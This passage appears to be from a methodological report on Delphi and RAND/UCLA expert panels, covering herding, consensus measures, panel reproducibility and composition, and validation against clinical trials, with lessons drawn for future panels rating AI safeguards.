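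When everyone instead moves a fraction $k$ of the way towards one central person's answer $x_c$, the new mean is $M + k(x_c - M)$, and whether it improves depends on whether that person is right. Delphi's anonymity should prevent anyone from becoming central by reputation, but an organiser can still make one expert central by circulating only that expert's comment. In the false-feedback experiments, the organiser took the central position by circulating a made-up answer.

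In a hypothetical panel, five experts estimate the percentage by which a safeguard reduces a risk. The true figure is 20%, and between rounds each expert moves their estimate halfway to the panel's mean.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Range | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Round 2 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

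The spread has halved, but the mean is exactly as far from the true figure as before. A reader who takes the spread for a margin of error will now think the estimate is twice as precise, even though the second-round range no longer includes the true figure. Expert A, who was right in the first round, has moved ten points away from it.

### How conformity raises measured consensus

Organisers measure consensus with many different indices, and conformity affects some far more than others. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, compared nine of them by simulation. Simulated experts gave random scores from 1 to 10 in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, every expert moved towards the average of the nearest large cluster of answers, by an amount that depended on a conformity setting from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the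 way). They ran each setting 1,000 times, with 20 experts and 12 questions, and recorded how much each index varied across the settings.

| Measure of agreement | Largest difference due to conformity |
|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) | 0.50 |
| Share of pairs who gave the same score | 0.48 |
| Share who gave the most popular score | 0.43 |
| Share of questions with unanimous answers | 0.25 |
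| Share within the most popular three-point band | 0.20 |
| Interquartile range, as a fraction of the scale | 0.08 |

The experts' first answers in this experiment were random numbers, so any agreement they gained came from conformity alone. With full conformity, they were unanimous on about a quarter of the questions. Kappa was the most inflated of the nine measures of agreement, because it is meant to correct for chance agreement but not for people copying each other.

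The fifth row is the closest to the usual Delphi rule, under which an item passes if enough of the panel choose one of the top few scores. A difference of 20 percentage points would take an item from 60 to 80 per cent, past the usual threshold. The interquartile range changed much less, probably because the simulated experts gathered in several clusters. A panel split between scores of 2 and 9 has a wide interquartile range however closely the experts within each cluster agree. But the interquartile range was by far the most sensitive to panel size. It varied by 0.40 of the scale, or about three and a half points, across panels of 6 to 50 experts, so it is a poor way to compare panels of different sizes.

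Real experts also respond to arguments, which the simulation left out, and nobody knows what conformity setting would describe them. In the schizophrenia panels, most answers did not change. The simulation estimates how much agreement conformity could produce, and it is useful mainly as a warning that a high kappa does not prove the experts knew something.

### Designs that limit herding

One remedy is to show panellists each other's reasons and let them revise their answers once before they see the median or the percentages. The evidence for this order is indirect. Rowe and Wright's experiment suggests that reasons cause fewer but better changes than statistics do, and the RAND experiment shows that relevant facts help, but neither tested the order. Bolger and colleagues showed panellists reasons and majorities together and found no net gain, so reasons alone may not improve the answers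 of a panel whose members cannot judge those reasons. An organiser who records answers after each step can also see how much the arguments changed the panel's answers and how much the numbers did.

Publishing the first-round answers requires only one extra table and lets readers notice herding, though it does not prevent it. In 1974, Sackman asked whether reports should show the full spread of first-round opinion. Barrios and colleagues argue that comparing rounds shows whether a consensus existed from the start or appeared only after feedback. This comparison is useful in cases such as the 2022 COVID-19 panel, where agreement rose between rounds. The best support for publishing first-round answers comes from Dalkey's almanac experiments, in which the first-round spread was the better guide to error.

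A report can also show which panellists changed their answers, in which direction and why. If it listed each panellist's answers from both rounds under a code number to preserve anonymity, a reader could calculate the covariance above and see whose stubbornness had shifted the result. Fish and colleagues showed that organisers can collect reasons for changes during ordinary surveys, though they did not set out to test whether having to give a reason makes people herd less. In a single class studied by Scheibe and colleagues, the participants who ended up closest to the most popular answers reported the most difficulty in giving and taking ideas through the feedback. This suggests that people may conform without learning from each other, and asking panellists about that difficulty takes only a minute.

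In Meijering and Tobi's randomised trial, reminding panellists of their own earlier answers reduced opinion change. Such reminders may reduce learning as well as herding. When panellists barely change their answers, their errors stay independent, but errors that feedback could have corrected also remain.

The most informative design would borrow from Brookes and colleagues. Before the second round, an organiser could randomly assign a third of the panel to see nothing, a third to see only reasons, and a third to see reasons and numbers. The first group would show how much answers change when people answer twice without feedback, which Barrios and colleagues could not measure. Comparing the other two groups would give an estimate of how much seeing the numbers moves answers. With 24 experts, the groups would be too small to reveal much about any single item, but if the panel rated several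 dozen safeguards, the organiser could pool the changes across all of them.

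## Medical panels repeated with different members

Medical researchers have put the same questions to different panels several times, mostly using a procedure that RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed in the mid-1980s. Its developers wanted to measure how often doctors operate on patients who do not need surgery and how often they fail to operate on patients who do.

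### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

Randomised trials are the best evidence on whether a medical procedure works, but they rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor meets. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how to fill the gaps with expert judgment. A panel rates the procedure separately for hundreds or even thousands of imaginary patients. The procedure is appropriate for a patient if, leaving cost aside, the expected health benefit exceeds the expected harm "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing".

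The organisers begin by reviewing the literature, so that every panellist has the same evidence. Meanwhile, doctors who know the procedure write a list of patient descriptions, called scenarios, by combining symptoms, medical history and test results. One list covered coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart through bypass surgery or a balloon catheter. A typical scenario was a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drugs, two diseased arteries, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk.

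The early panels had nine members, and Fitch and colleagues recommend between seven and 15. Each panellist first rates every scenario alone, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). Rating benefits against harms is closer to judging whether a measure works than rating agreement with a statement is. However, a 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge, and the results don't separate the two.

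The panellists then meet for a day or two. Each receives the spread of first-round ratings along with their own. A moderator leads a discussion of the scenarios on which they differ but does not press anyone to agree. Sometimes the panellists discover that they had different patients in mind, and they can then split the scenario or rewrite a definition. After the discussion, they rate everything again individually. The face-to-face discussion makes this a modified Delphi.

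The procedure counts as appropriate for that patient if the median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel is polarised or its ratings cover the whole scale, the procedure counts as uncertain whatever the median. Panellists may also rate whether an appropriate procedure is necessary, meaning it would be wrong not to offer it.

In 1995, a Swiss panel rated back surgery for a severely disabled patient with a herniated disc, major muscle weakness and less than six months of sciatica. One other treatment had not cured the patient. The nine panellists gave ratings of 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median was 7, so the panel's rating was "appropriate". If three of the seven panellists who chose 7 or more had been replaced by people who chose 6, the median would have been 6 and the panel's rating "uncertain".

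### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reproducibility is the share of scenarios that two panels classify the same way, but it can be misleading when one classification is rare. Suppose two panels each judge the same 1,000 scenarios, and each calls 50 inappropriate.

| | Panel B: inappropriate | Panel B: not inappropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: inappropriate | 25 | 25 | 50 |
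| Panel A: not inappropriate | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The panels agree on 950 scenarios, or 95 per cent, yet panel B rejects half of panel A's verdicts of "inappropriate". Two panels that handed out the same number of these verdicts at random would already agree on 90.5 per cent of scenarios, because $0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.905$. Kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement the panels achieve. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

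$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.47.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each panel had called half of the scenarios inappropriate and the panels had still agreed on 950, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.90.

A high kappa between panels is better evidence of reliability than a high kappa within one, because separate panels cannot copy each other the way the simulated experts in Birko and colleagues' study did.

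### Three panels for each operation

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (*The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, 1998) ran three parallel panels on coronary revascularisation and three on hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. Specialist societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew nine at random for each panel, keeping the mix of specialties the same. The three panels on each operation then rated the same scenarios independently.

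| Judgment | Agreement between each pair of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation: inappropriate or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation: necessary or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy: inappropriate or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The coronary panels agreed about as often on inappropriate use as on necessary use, but kappa was much lower for inappropriate use, probably because they seldom called the procedure inappropriate. By the usual formula for kappa, their figures imply that they did so in only about one scenario in 20.

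One of the hysterectomy panels seems to have disagreed with the other two more often than they disagreed with each other. Each scenario could receive only one of two labels, so whenever the three panels were not unanimous, exactly one differed from the other two. The three agreement rates imply that one panel was the exception on about 22 per cent of the scenarios, and the other two on about 8 and 4 per cent. If the organisers had convened only the first panel, they could not have learned this from its ratings.

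Fitch and colleagues conjecture that the method is most reliable when a panel can extrapolate from solid evidence. The evidence was much stronger for coronary revascularisation than for hysterectomy, and the raw agreement rates fit the conjecture, but the kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical for the two operations. Two operations are also too few to settle the question. If the conjecture is right, panels on AI safeguards should be among the less reproducible ones, because they have few experiments to extrapolate from.

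The differences grew when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to real patients who had undergone the operations. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, so one panel's ratings could imply twice as much unnecessary surgery as another's. The proportion classified as necessary varied by 20 per cent.

Panels can agree on most scenarios and still differ this much, because a few disagreements can double a small percentage. If one panel calls 4 per cent of operations inappropriate and another calls 8 per cent inappropriate, they may still agree on 96 per cent of operations. Real patients also fall into only some of the scenarios. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, the panels scored 2,894 scenarios, but 259 were enough to describe all 1,020 patients whose records the researchers examined,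 so agreement on the other 2,635 had no bearing on those patients.

Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the ratings may help to compare levels of appropriate surgery between populations but should not by themselves direct an individual's care. In *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (2012), Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the methodological studies and supported the method for assessing overuse and underuse, which also concerns groups of patients. A government deciding whether to require a particular safeguard is in much the same position as a doctor treating one patient. It needs the panel's rating of that safeguard to be right, and a high rate of agreement across a long list does not guarantee this.

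Panels are nevertheless more dependable than single experts. *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* compared a group of physicians with the official panel on 68 scenarios. The group's overall classification matched the panel's on 84 per cent of them. Individual physicians' agreement with the panel, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.05, barely better than chance, to 0.76. How closely a single expert agrees with the panel can therefore depend heavily on which expert is consulted.

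### Doctors who perform the procedure

Shekelle and colleagues kept the mix of specialties constant. Other researchers have varied it, and the ratings tend to shift in a predictable direction.

*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had only chiropractors, who use the treatment, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. The chiropractors' panel was more likely to rate manipulation as appropriate. But both panels rated it inappropriate more often than appropriate, so the chiropractors were not simply endorsing their own treatment. Because there was only one panel of each kind, some of the difference could be the ordinary variation that Shekelle and colleagues later found between panels with the same mix of members.

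The same tendency appears within mixed panels. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* concerns surgery for a dangerous swelling of the main artery in the abdomen. Across 782 scenarios, the panel's vascular surgeons rated appropriateness 5.1 on average, and the other doctors rated it 4.5. Across the 221 scenarios the panel also considered for necessity, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. Both differences were statistically significant, but a summary of the whole panel would not have shown them.

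Fitch and colleagues describe a similar ranking in other mixed panels, citing a 1995 study by Kahan and others and one of their own. Doctors who perform the procedure give the highest ratings, doctors in related specialties come next, and primary care doctors give the lowest. They also cite a 1992 study by Leape and others, which, like Coulter's, found that panels from a single discipline rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do.

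A one-point difference between doctors' ratings on a nine-point scale can change a panel's result. Suppose that, for a certain patient, every doctor who performs an operation rates it 7 and every other doctor rates it 6. A panel of three doctors who perform the operation and six who don't has a median of 6, so the operation is classed as uncertain. If six perform it and three don't, the median is 7 and the operation is classed as appropriate, even though no doctor has changed their rating.

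Organisers routinely choose which medical professions to include, and different choices can be defensible. Fitch and colleagues describe an American coronary panel with three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who carry out invasive procedures, one who does not, and two general internists. A Spanish panel had four heart surgeons and eight cardiologists, half of whom carried out invasive procedures. It had no internists because they do not take part in decisions about coronary treatment in Spain. Fitch and colleagues also advise organisers to avoid people with rigid views on the subject, which gives organisers some power to select members by opinion as well as by profession.

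Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, reviewed 22 comparisons of participants within groups and 30 comparisons between groups. They confirmed that practitioners who perform a procedure tend to favour it, and found little general evidence about the effect of any other characteristic. Judgments from different countries showed no clear pattern. They also found that people subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were.

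Both findings could be explained by self-interest or by first-hand knowledge. A surgeon sees which patients recover and which do badly, and a doctor whose work is measured against a target may know how that target can go wrong. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ratings alone. Hutchings and Raine recommend mixed groups because they can take account of a wider range of opinions. That is a good reason to use them, but the middle of those opinions can still be wrong.

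If the pattern carries over to AI, engineers who build a technical safeguard will tend to rate it higher than outsiders do, and companies that would have to obey a new rule will tend to rate it lower. Reporting each group's results separately would at least show readers how much the panel's overall rating depends on who is on it.

### When one consensus covers two opinions

Muñoz Olivar, Gómez Quintero and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators for palliative care integration in primary health care*, divided a Colombian Delphi panel of 23 health professionals by standing rather than profession. They scored each expert on reputation, years of experience, highest degree and publications. The 16 with higher scores formed a "strategic" group, and the other seven formed an "operational" one. Over two rounds, the panel rated the relevance, feasibility and validity of 35 possible measures of how well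 primary care provides palliative care.

The researchers then combined each expert's three ratings of a measure into one score and used a clustering program to find the measures that each group rated most favourably. The strategic group's list had 13 measures and the operational group's had nine, but only four were on both. (The article's discussion gives ten instead of 13, but only 13 fits its final list of 18 measures.) The strategic experts favoured measures such as a national law, a national strategy and training programmes, while the operational experts favoured a directory of services, a budget for palliative care and the share of hospital admissions due to illnesses that require palliative care.

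The panel as a whole had reached consensus on all 18 measures, including the share of people with health insurance. The strategic group gave that measure a median combined score of 17.0, close to the maximum of 17.3, but the operational group gave it only 13.9. The strategic group made up 70 per cent of the panel, so its opinion dominated the pooled result.

Seven people are too few to establish what operational experts generally believe. Randomly splitting 23 people into groups of 16 and seven would also produce two different lists, and the researchers did not report how much such lists would usually differ. The study is better evidence that a consensus can hide disagreement than that members' standing causes the disagreement.

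### How many people a repeatable panel needs

Running several panels is expensive, so researchers sometimes simulate repeated panels by drawing many small ones from one large survey. Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, did this with three international Delphi surveys. Two were about what reports of certain clinical trials should contain, and the third was about which outcomes burn-care trials should measure. The analysis covered 1,061 people, who had rated 22, 77 and 88 items in the three surveys respectively.

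For each panel size, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from each survey with replacement, so the same person could appear in a sample more than once. They calculated the median rating of every item in each sample and counted how many medians exactly matched those in the full survey.

| People in sample | Trials using substitute outcomes (175 people) | Social and psychological trials (333) | Burn care (553) | Average |
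|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| 40 | 77% | 71% | 81% | 76% |
| 60 | 82% | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| 80 | 86% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| 200 | 91% | 88% | 91% | 90% |

Manyara and colleagues recommend at least 60 to 80 participants, the range in which all three surveys passed 80 per cent. Going from 80 to 160 people added only about three percentage points. The test is strict in that a median of 8 instead of 9 counts as a failure, even if both would lead to the same decision. It is lenient in that it compares each sample with the full survey, not with another sample. Two panels of 20 that each match the survey on 67 per cent of items would usually match each other on fewer.

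On average, 69 per cent of items reached consensus in samples of 20 and 68 per cent in samples of 500, although the share varied much more among the small samples. About a third of the medians in a sample of 20 nevertheless differ from those of the full survey. The number of agreed items therefore does not show whether a panel was large enough.

The survey on substitute outcomes had only 34 researchers and 29 clinicians, so samples of 80 from either group counted the same people several times. In these samples, medians reached only 73 per cent replicability for researchers, compared with 86 per cent for clinicians. The researchers' figure does not show how replicable the medians would be if an organiser recruited 80 different researchers.

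Manyara and colleagues also used only first-round ratings, which people gave before seeing any feedback. Feedback and discussion might bring separate panels closer together, or might push them further apart if each panel follows its own early majority or its most persuasive member. Parallel panels that complete the whole process, like those of Shekelle and colleagues, can capture either effect.

A more basic limit is that resampling cannot detect a bias that the whole pool shares. Suppose that $q$ is the rating an item deserves, $b$ is the pool's shared bias, and $\bar e$ is the average of the individual errors in a group. Using means for simplicity, the difference between a sample and its pool is

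$$(q + b + \bar e_{\text{sample}}) - (q + b + \bar e_{\text{pool}}) = \bar e_{\text{sample}} - \bar e_{\text{pool}}.$$

The bias cancels out, so replicability would be the same whether $b$ were zero or three points. Larger samples bring the answer closer to the pool's answer, $q + b$, rather than to $q$.

In the ratings of artery surgery, for example, large samples of vascular surgeons would average about 5.1, and large samples of other doctors about 4.5. Both averages could be almost perfectly replicable, but at most one can be right, and only data on patients could show whether either is.

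Statistical estimates based on one panel's ratings also cannot predict the verdict of a panel with different opinions. Fitch and colleagues describe software from Erasmus University Rotterdam that showed urologists a panel's advice on treating an enlarged prostate. For one type of patient, it gave a 96 per cent probability that the panel would again rate surgery appropriate if it repeated the process. The program calculated this figure from patterns in that panel's own ratings, which allowed it to smooth out the panel's inconsistencies.

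Even parallel panels usually draw their members from the same pool. Shekelle and colleagues chose all their panellists from experts nominated by specialist societies, so their kappas do not show how doctors outside those lists would have rated the scenarios. In the survey on social and psychological trials, the organisers invited about 1,500 people, and Manyara and colleagues could use the ratings of 333. If the people who never replied had less faith in the proposed guideline, samples drawn from the 333 would not reveal it.

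## Medical panels compared with clinical trials

Patient outcomes are a better check on an expert panel than a second panel, which may share the first one's mistakes. Doctors often use a treatment for years before anyone tests it in a large trial. When the results come out, researchers can see whether the experts were right.

### Carotid surgery before and after the trials

Carotid endarterectomy clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes, but it can also cause them. The operation was controversial in the 1980s because nobody had proved that it worked, according to *Revisiting the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy* (2003). In 1984, RAND asked nine nationally influential physicians to rate the operation in 864 scenarios, using the modified Delphi described in the previous section. After discussion, they agreed on 54 per cent of the scenarios and disagreed on 18 per cent.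 Only one randomised trial existed at the time, as Fitch and colleagues note, and six more followed over the next 14 years.

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared the ratings with the results of the later trials. The trials confirmed 44 ratings, which covered almost 30 per cent of the operations surgeons performed in 1981, and refuted none. This is strong evidence for the method because the question divided the profession and the panel gave its ratings before the results existed.

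However, 44 ratings are only about 5 per cent of the 864, and the trials left the rest unsettled. Nor do they amount to 44 separate tests, because one trial can confirm the ratings for many similar patients. Suppose a panel is wrong on a share $w$ of its ratings. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without an error is $(1-w)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably plausible:

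$$w_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the panel's perfect record amounts to 44 independent tests, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its error rate is 6.6 per cent. If it amounts to six, one for each later trial, the limit is 39 per cent. The true number is unknown, so the panel's error rate could be low or fairly high.

Even a correct rating may not apply in a particular hospital, because panellists using the method rate a procedure as an average physician would perform it in an average setting. Winslow, Solomon and colleagues (1991), in *The Appropriateness of Carotid Endarterectomy*, found that 9.8 per cent of patients in three areas died within 30 days of the operation or left hospital with lasting damage from a stroke. They concluded that where complications were this common, the risks would almost certainly outweigh the benefits, even for patients whose scenario the panel had rated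 appropriate. A panel on AI safeguards could likewise be right that skilled testers find most flaws and still mislead a company that hires unskilled ones.

Researchers still needed trials and new panels after the panel gave its ratings. After the trials, the number of carotid operations in the United States doubled, and researchers asked a new panel to rate 1,557 scenarios in light of the trial results.

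### Heart patients who went without the recommended treatment

Hemingway and others (2001) tested a panel's ratings without a trial. Nine experts rated how appropriate bypass surgery and balloon treatment were for different kinds of heart patient. The researchers then followed 2,552 patients at three London hospitals for a median of 30 months after angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The patients' doctors chose treatments without regard to the ratings, so many patients did not receive the treatment the panel considered appropriate.

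Bypass surgery was appropriate for 1,353 patients by the panel's ratings, but 26 per cent of them received only drugs. These patients died or had a heart attack at about four times the rate of those who had the surgery (hazard ratio 4.08, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.82 to 5.93), and their odds of chest pain at follow-up were about three times as high. Balloon treatment was appropriate for 908 patients by the panel's ratings, but 34 per cent of them received only drugs. Their odds of chest pain were about twice as high as those of patients who had the balloon treatment.

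The weakness of this comparison is that doctors decided who had surgery. They may have kept the frailest patients on drugs, and frail patients die more often whatever their treatment. An invented example shows how large this effect would have to be to explain the whole difference. Suppose that bypass surgery does nothing, and that 3 per cent of robust patients and 30 per cent of frail ones will die or have a heart attack. If 10 per cent of the surgical patients are frail, their overall rate is 5.7 per cent. For the drug patients to have about four times that rate, 75 per cent of them would have to be frail. Doctors rarely sort patients so sharply by a single trait that raises risk tenfold, so frailty is more likely to explain part of the difference than all of it.

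The researchers also found a graded relationship between rating and outcome across the whole scale. We would expect this if the ratings tracked the benefit of treatment, but selection could also produce some of the pattern. When the case for surgery is overwhelming, a doctor probably withholds it only for a very serious reason, so the untreated patients with the highest ratings may also be the sickest.

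Other follow-up studies had similar results and the same weakness. Fitch and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which Kravitz and others followed patients who met a US panel's criteria for necessary treatment. After a year, 16.7 per cent of those treated with drugs had died, compared with 9.7 per cent of those who had bypass surgery, but balloon treatment brought no survival advantage. Another study followed heart attack patients in California who met the criteria for necessary angiography. Those who had it were 71 per cent less likely to die of heart disease over the next few years, even after statistical adjustment. Angiography produces images and can save lives only through the treatment that follows, so a difference this large suggests that healthier patients were more likely to get it.

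In *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures*, a letter responding to the London study, Modest (2001) objected that recommendations for heart surgery rested largely on data from the 1970s and early 1980s, before more aggressive drug treatments were available. Better drugs could have made surgery unnecessary for some patients for whom the panel would still have recommended it. However, the London patients treated with drugs did worse than those who had surgery, which weakens the objection to the extent that the two groups were comparable.

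A randomised trial would remove the selection problem, but it would mean withholding an operation that a panel had just called beneficial, which many doctors would consider unethical. The carotid trials avoided this difficulty because the medical profession had not accepted the operation as proven.

### A careful panel that later trials did not support

Around 2000, some doctors treated breast cancer with chemotherapy so strong that it destroyed the patient's bone marrow. They collected the patient's own blood-forming cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. In *Delphi-panel analysis of appropriateness of high-dose chemotherapy* (2000), Gale, Park and colleagues asked nine breast cancer experts to rate how appropriate this treatment was compared with conventional chemotherapy. The researchers searched the medical literature and combined clinical details into 2,058 scenarios for the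 panel to rate. Where the cancer had not spread beyond the breast and nearby tissue, the panel rated the treatment appropriate if ten or more lymph nodes contained cancer, uncertain for four to nine, and inappropriate for three or fewer.

A randomised trial published in 2003 enrolled 540 women with at least ten affected nodes. Among the 511 eligible women, those who had the high-dose treatment did not, on average, live longer or stay free of disease longer than those who had only conventional chemotherapy. Nine women in the high-dose group died of transplant complications, and nine developed leukaemia or a related blood disorder. The treatment delayed recurrence in the 417 women who met the strictest entry criteria, but the researchers concluded that conventional chemotherapy should remain the standard.

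*High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer* (Pedrazzoli, 2011) reported pooled results from 15 trials. High-dose treatment reduced the rate of relapse or death by 13 per cent. Deaths alone were 6 per cent lower, which was not statistically significant, and no subgroup of patients had a significant survival benefit. A doctor who puts great weight on delaying a relapse might still defend the panel's rating, but the survival results give little support to the panel's cut-off at ten nodes.

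The London study also found that the type of benefit depended on the treatment, and that balloon treatment mainly relieved pain. An appropriateness rating combines survival, symptoms and side effects in one number, so a later trial can support the rating on one outcome and undermine it on another. Organisers of AI panels can avoid this ambiguity by asking about one outcome at a time, such as the number of successful attacks.

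### Textbooks that lagged behind the trials

Antman and others (1992) studied about 30 years of expert advice on heart attacks. The experts gave their advice in textbook chapters and review articles, so the study was not a Delphi study.

The researchers used cumulative meta-analysis to find out what the experts could have known. They pooled all the existing trials of a treatment, then repeated the calculation each time a new trial appeared. This gave them a running estimate of the treatment's effect on deaths, which they compared with the advice experts were publishing at the time.

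Medical experts' advice often lagged behind the results of clinical trials. Review articles failed to mention important advances or were slow to recommend treatments that prevented deaths. Some experts continued to recommend treatments that did not reduce deaths or might cause harm. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* cites clot-dissolving drugs as a treatment that experts recommended late, and concludes that the old system of expert reviews "simply did not work", at least for heart attacks.

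The textbook authors did worse than the carotid panel, but the two tasks required different skills. The textbook authors had to keep up with existing trials, while the panel had to anticipate trials that nobody had yet run. The textbook authors' failure is a good reason to give every panellist a systematic review of the evidence, but it does not show that the same experts would have done badly in a Delphi that included one.

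Pooled trials can also mislead. The editorial *Misleading meta-analysis* describes how seven small trials of magnesium, another treatment for heart attacks, together seemed to show a clear benefit. In 1993 one analysis called magnesium "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" and urged doctors to adopt it without delay. Then a very large trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. Experts who did not recommend magnesium would have looked out of date in 1993 if judged against the pooled trials, but two years later they looked right. Some of the delay that Antman and others found may therefore have been reasonable caution, although caution cannot explain why experts kept recommending useless treatments.

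### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Researchers can check whether a recommendation's strength matches the evidence for it, even when nobody knows whether the recommendation is correct. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) reports this check for 2,528 recommendations from guidelines on heart disease, by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, and on cancer, by the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Both sets label some recommendations as based on consensus or expert opinion and others as based on evidence.

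The researchers focused on recommendations that the guideline panel had rated as based on low-quality evidence. Such evidence can still justify a strong recommendation in some situations, for example when a patient will probably die without treatment and a drug might help. Two reviewers judged whether each strong recommendation fitted one of five such situations.

| Recommendations resting on low-quality evidence | Heart: consensus | Heart: evidence-based | Cancer: consensus | Cancer: evidence-based |
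|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 304 | 292 | 112 |
| Strong | 58% | 38% | 32% | 27% |
| Strong without an accepted justification | 56% | 31% | 25% | 9% |
| Share of strong recommendations that favour the intervention | 98% | 81% | 83% | 60% |

In both fields, panels working by consensus made more strong recommendations on weak evidence. For cancer, the gap in the second row is only five percentage points. Yao and colleagues estimated that consensus nearly tripled the odds of such a recommendation after adjusting for differences between guidelines, but their confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 7.8. Strong recommendations made by consensus were also more likely to favour intervening (last row), although the researchers did not test whether those interventions worked.

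Yao and colleagues did not examine Delphi panels separately, and one of their examples of a consensus recommendation is labelled "informal consensus". Their results therefore concern consensus in guideline panels generally. Some of the recommendations they counted as unjustified may also just be common sense. One of their examples advises doctors to calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient, which few people would say needs a trial. The researchers acknowledge that they did not look for such statements of good practice.

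How strongly panels word their advice evidently depends a great deal on each organisation's own habits, as well as on the consensus label. Yao and colleagues cite earlier studies of three organisations that issue only evidence-based recommendations. When the evidence was low-quality, the World Health Organization made strong recommendations 53 per cent of the time and the Endocrine Society 47 per cent, but UpToDate, an online reference for doctors, did so only 8.4 per cent of the time.

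One of the accepted justifications is particularly relevant to AI. If a risk is catastrophic and a safeguard is cheap, experts can reasonably recommend it strongly without knowing whether it works. A strong recommendation made for this reason is not evidence that the safeguard works, but guideline panels seldom say which justification they are relying on. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of a set of national guidelines, found that most such recommendations fitted one of the five situations, but found no statement of this in any of the guidelines.

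### The conditions for a panel to be right

The carotid panel had a literature review, narrowly described patients and at least some observed results to reason from. Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) tested the value of a literature review in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*. They recruited 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals in England, divided into 16 groups. The groups rated four treatments, including antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, for chronic back pain, chronic fatigue syndrome and irritable bowel syndrome. All the groups rated each scenario before and after a discussion, but only some received a literature review.

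The final ratings matched the research evidence on 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. Groups that had received the review of that evidence matched it more often. The review had no significant effect on disagreement within groups, so a reader could not have told from the level of agreement alone which groups had received it.

Groups' judgements were also more likely to match the evidence when it agreed with what clinicians already believed, so giving panellists a review of the evidence does not ensure that they accept it. The judgements of groups made up only of general practitioners matched the evidence more often than those of mixed groups, although Hutchings and Raine later recommended mixed groups.

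Narrow descriptions help because a treatment can benefit one patient and harm another, and because a later trial can test a rating only if it is clear which patients the rating covers. They also make the panel's task much longer. A Spanish heart panel rated about 2,000 scenarios, and the organisers later found 90 possible inconsistencies. Fitch and colleagues report that most were borderline cases in which one or two panellists could have changed the result. The panel met again and changed some of its ratings, nearly always towards recommending treatment.

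But the breast cancer panel also had a literature search and narrow scenarios, so these two conditions are not enough. The best explanation for its failure may be the poor quality of its evidence. Gale and colleagues acknowledged that doctors had selected which women received the high-dose treatment, that the timing of treatment had biased comparisons, and that the recent randomised trials contradicted one another. Experts who had seen these patients do well could easily have credited the treatment for results that came from the patients' better prospects. The carotid panel had only one earlier trial, but surgeons could see within days whether an operation had caused a stroke. Two panels are too few to show that this difference in evidence determined how well they did.

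An AI panel can meet the first two conditions if its organisers send every member the same review of published tests and incidents and describe each safeguard in detail. Many AI questionnaires ask for one overall rating of a broad measure, which is like asking whether heart surgery is appropriate without describing the patient. Organisers can instead replace a term such as "outside testing" with a specified number of testers, period of access, type of model and type of attacker. Four types of attacker, three levels of access and three ways of releasing a model would already make 36 scenarios for each safeguard.

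The third condition is much harder to meet. For some technical safeguards, experts can draw on experiments in which testers attack a protected model and count how often they succeed. Similar evidence is rare for legal and organisational safeguards, and an attack that a safeguard prevented may leave no trace. Exceptions include a randomised trial, covered in a later section, that tested experts' predictions about AI risk. For most safeguards, though, an AI panel has less evidence than the carotid panel had in 1984.

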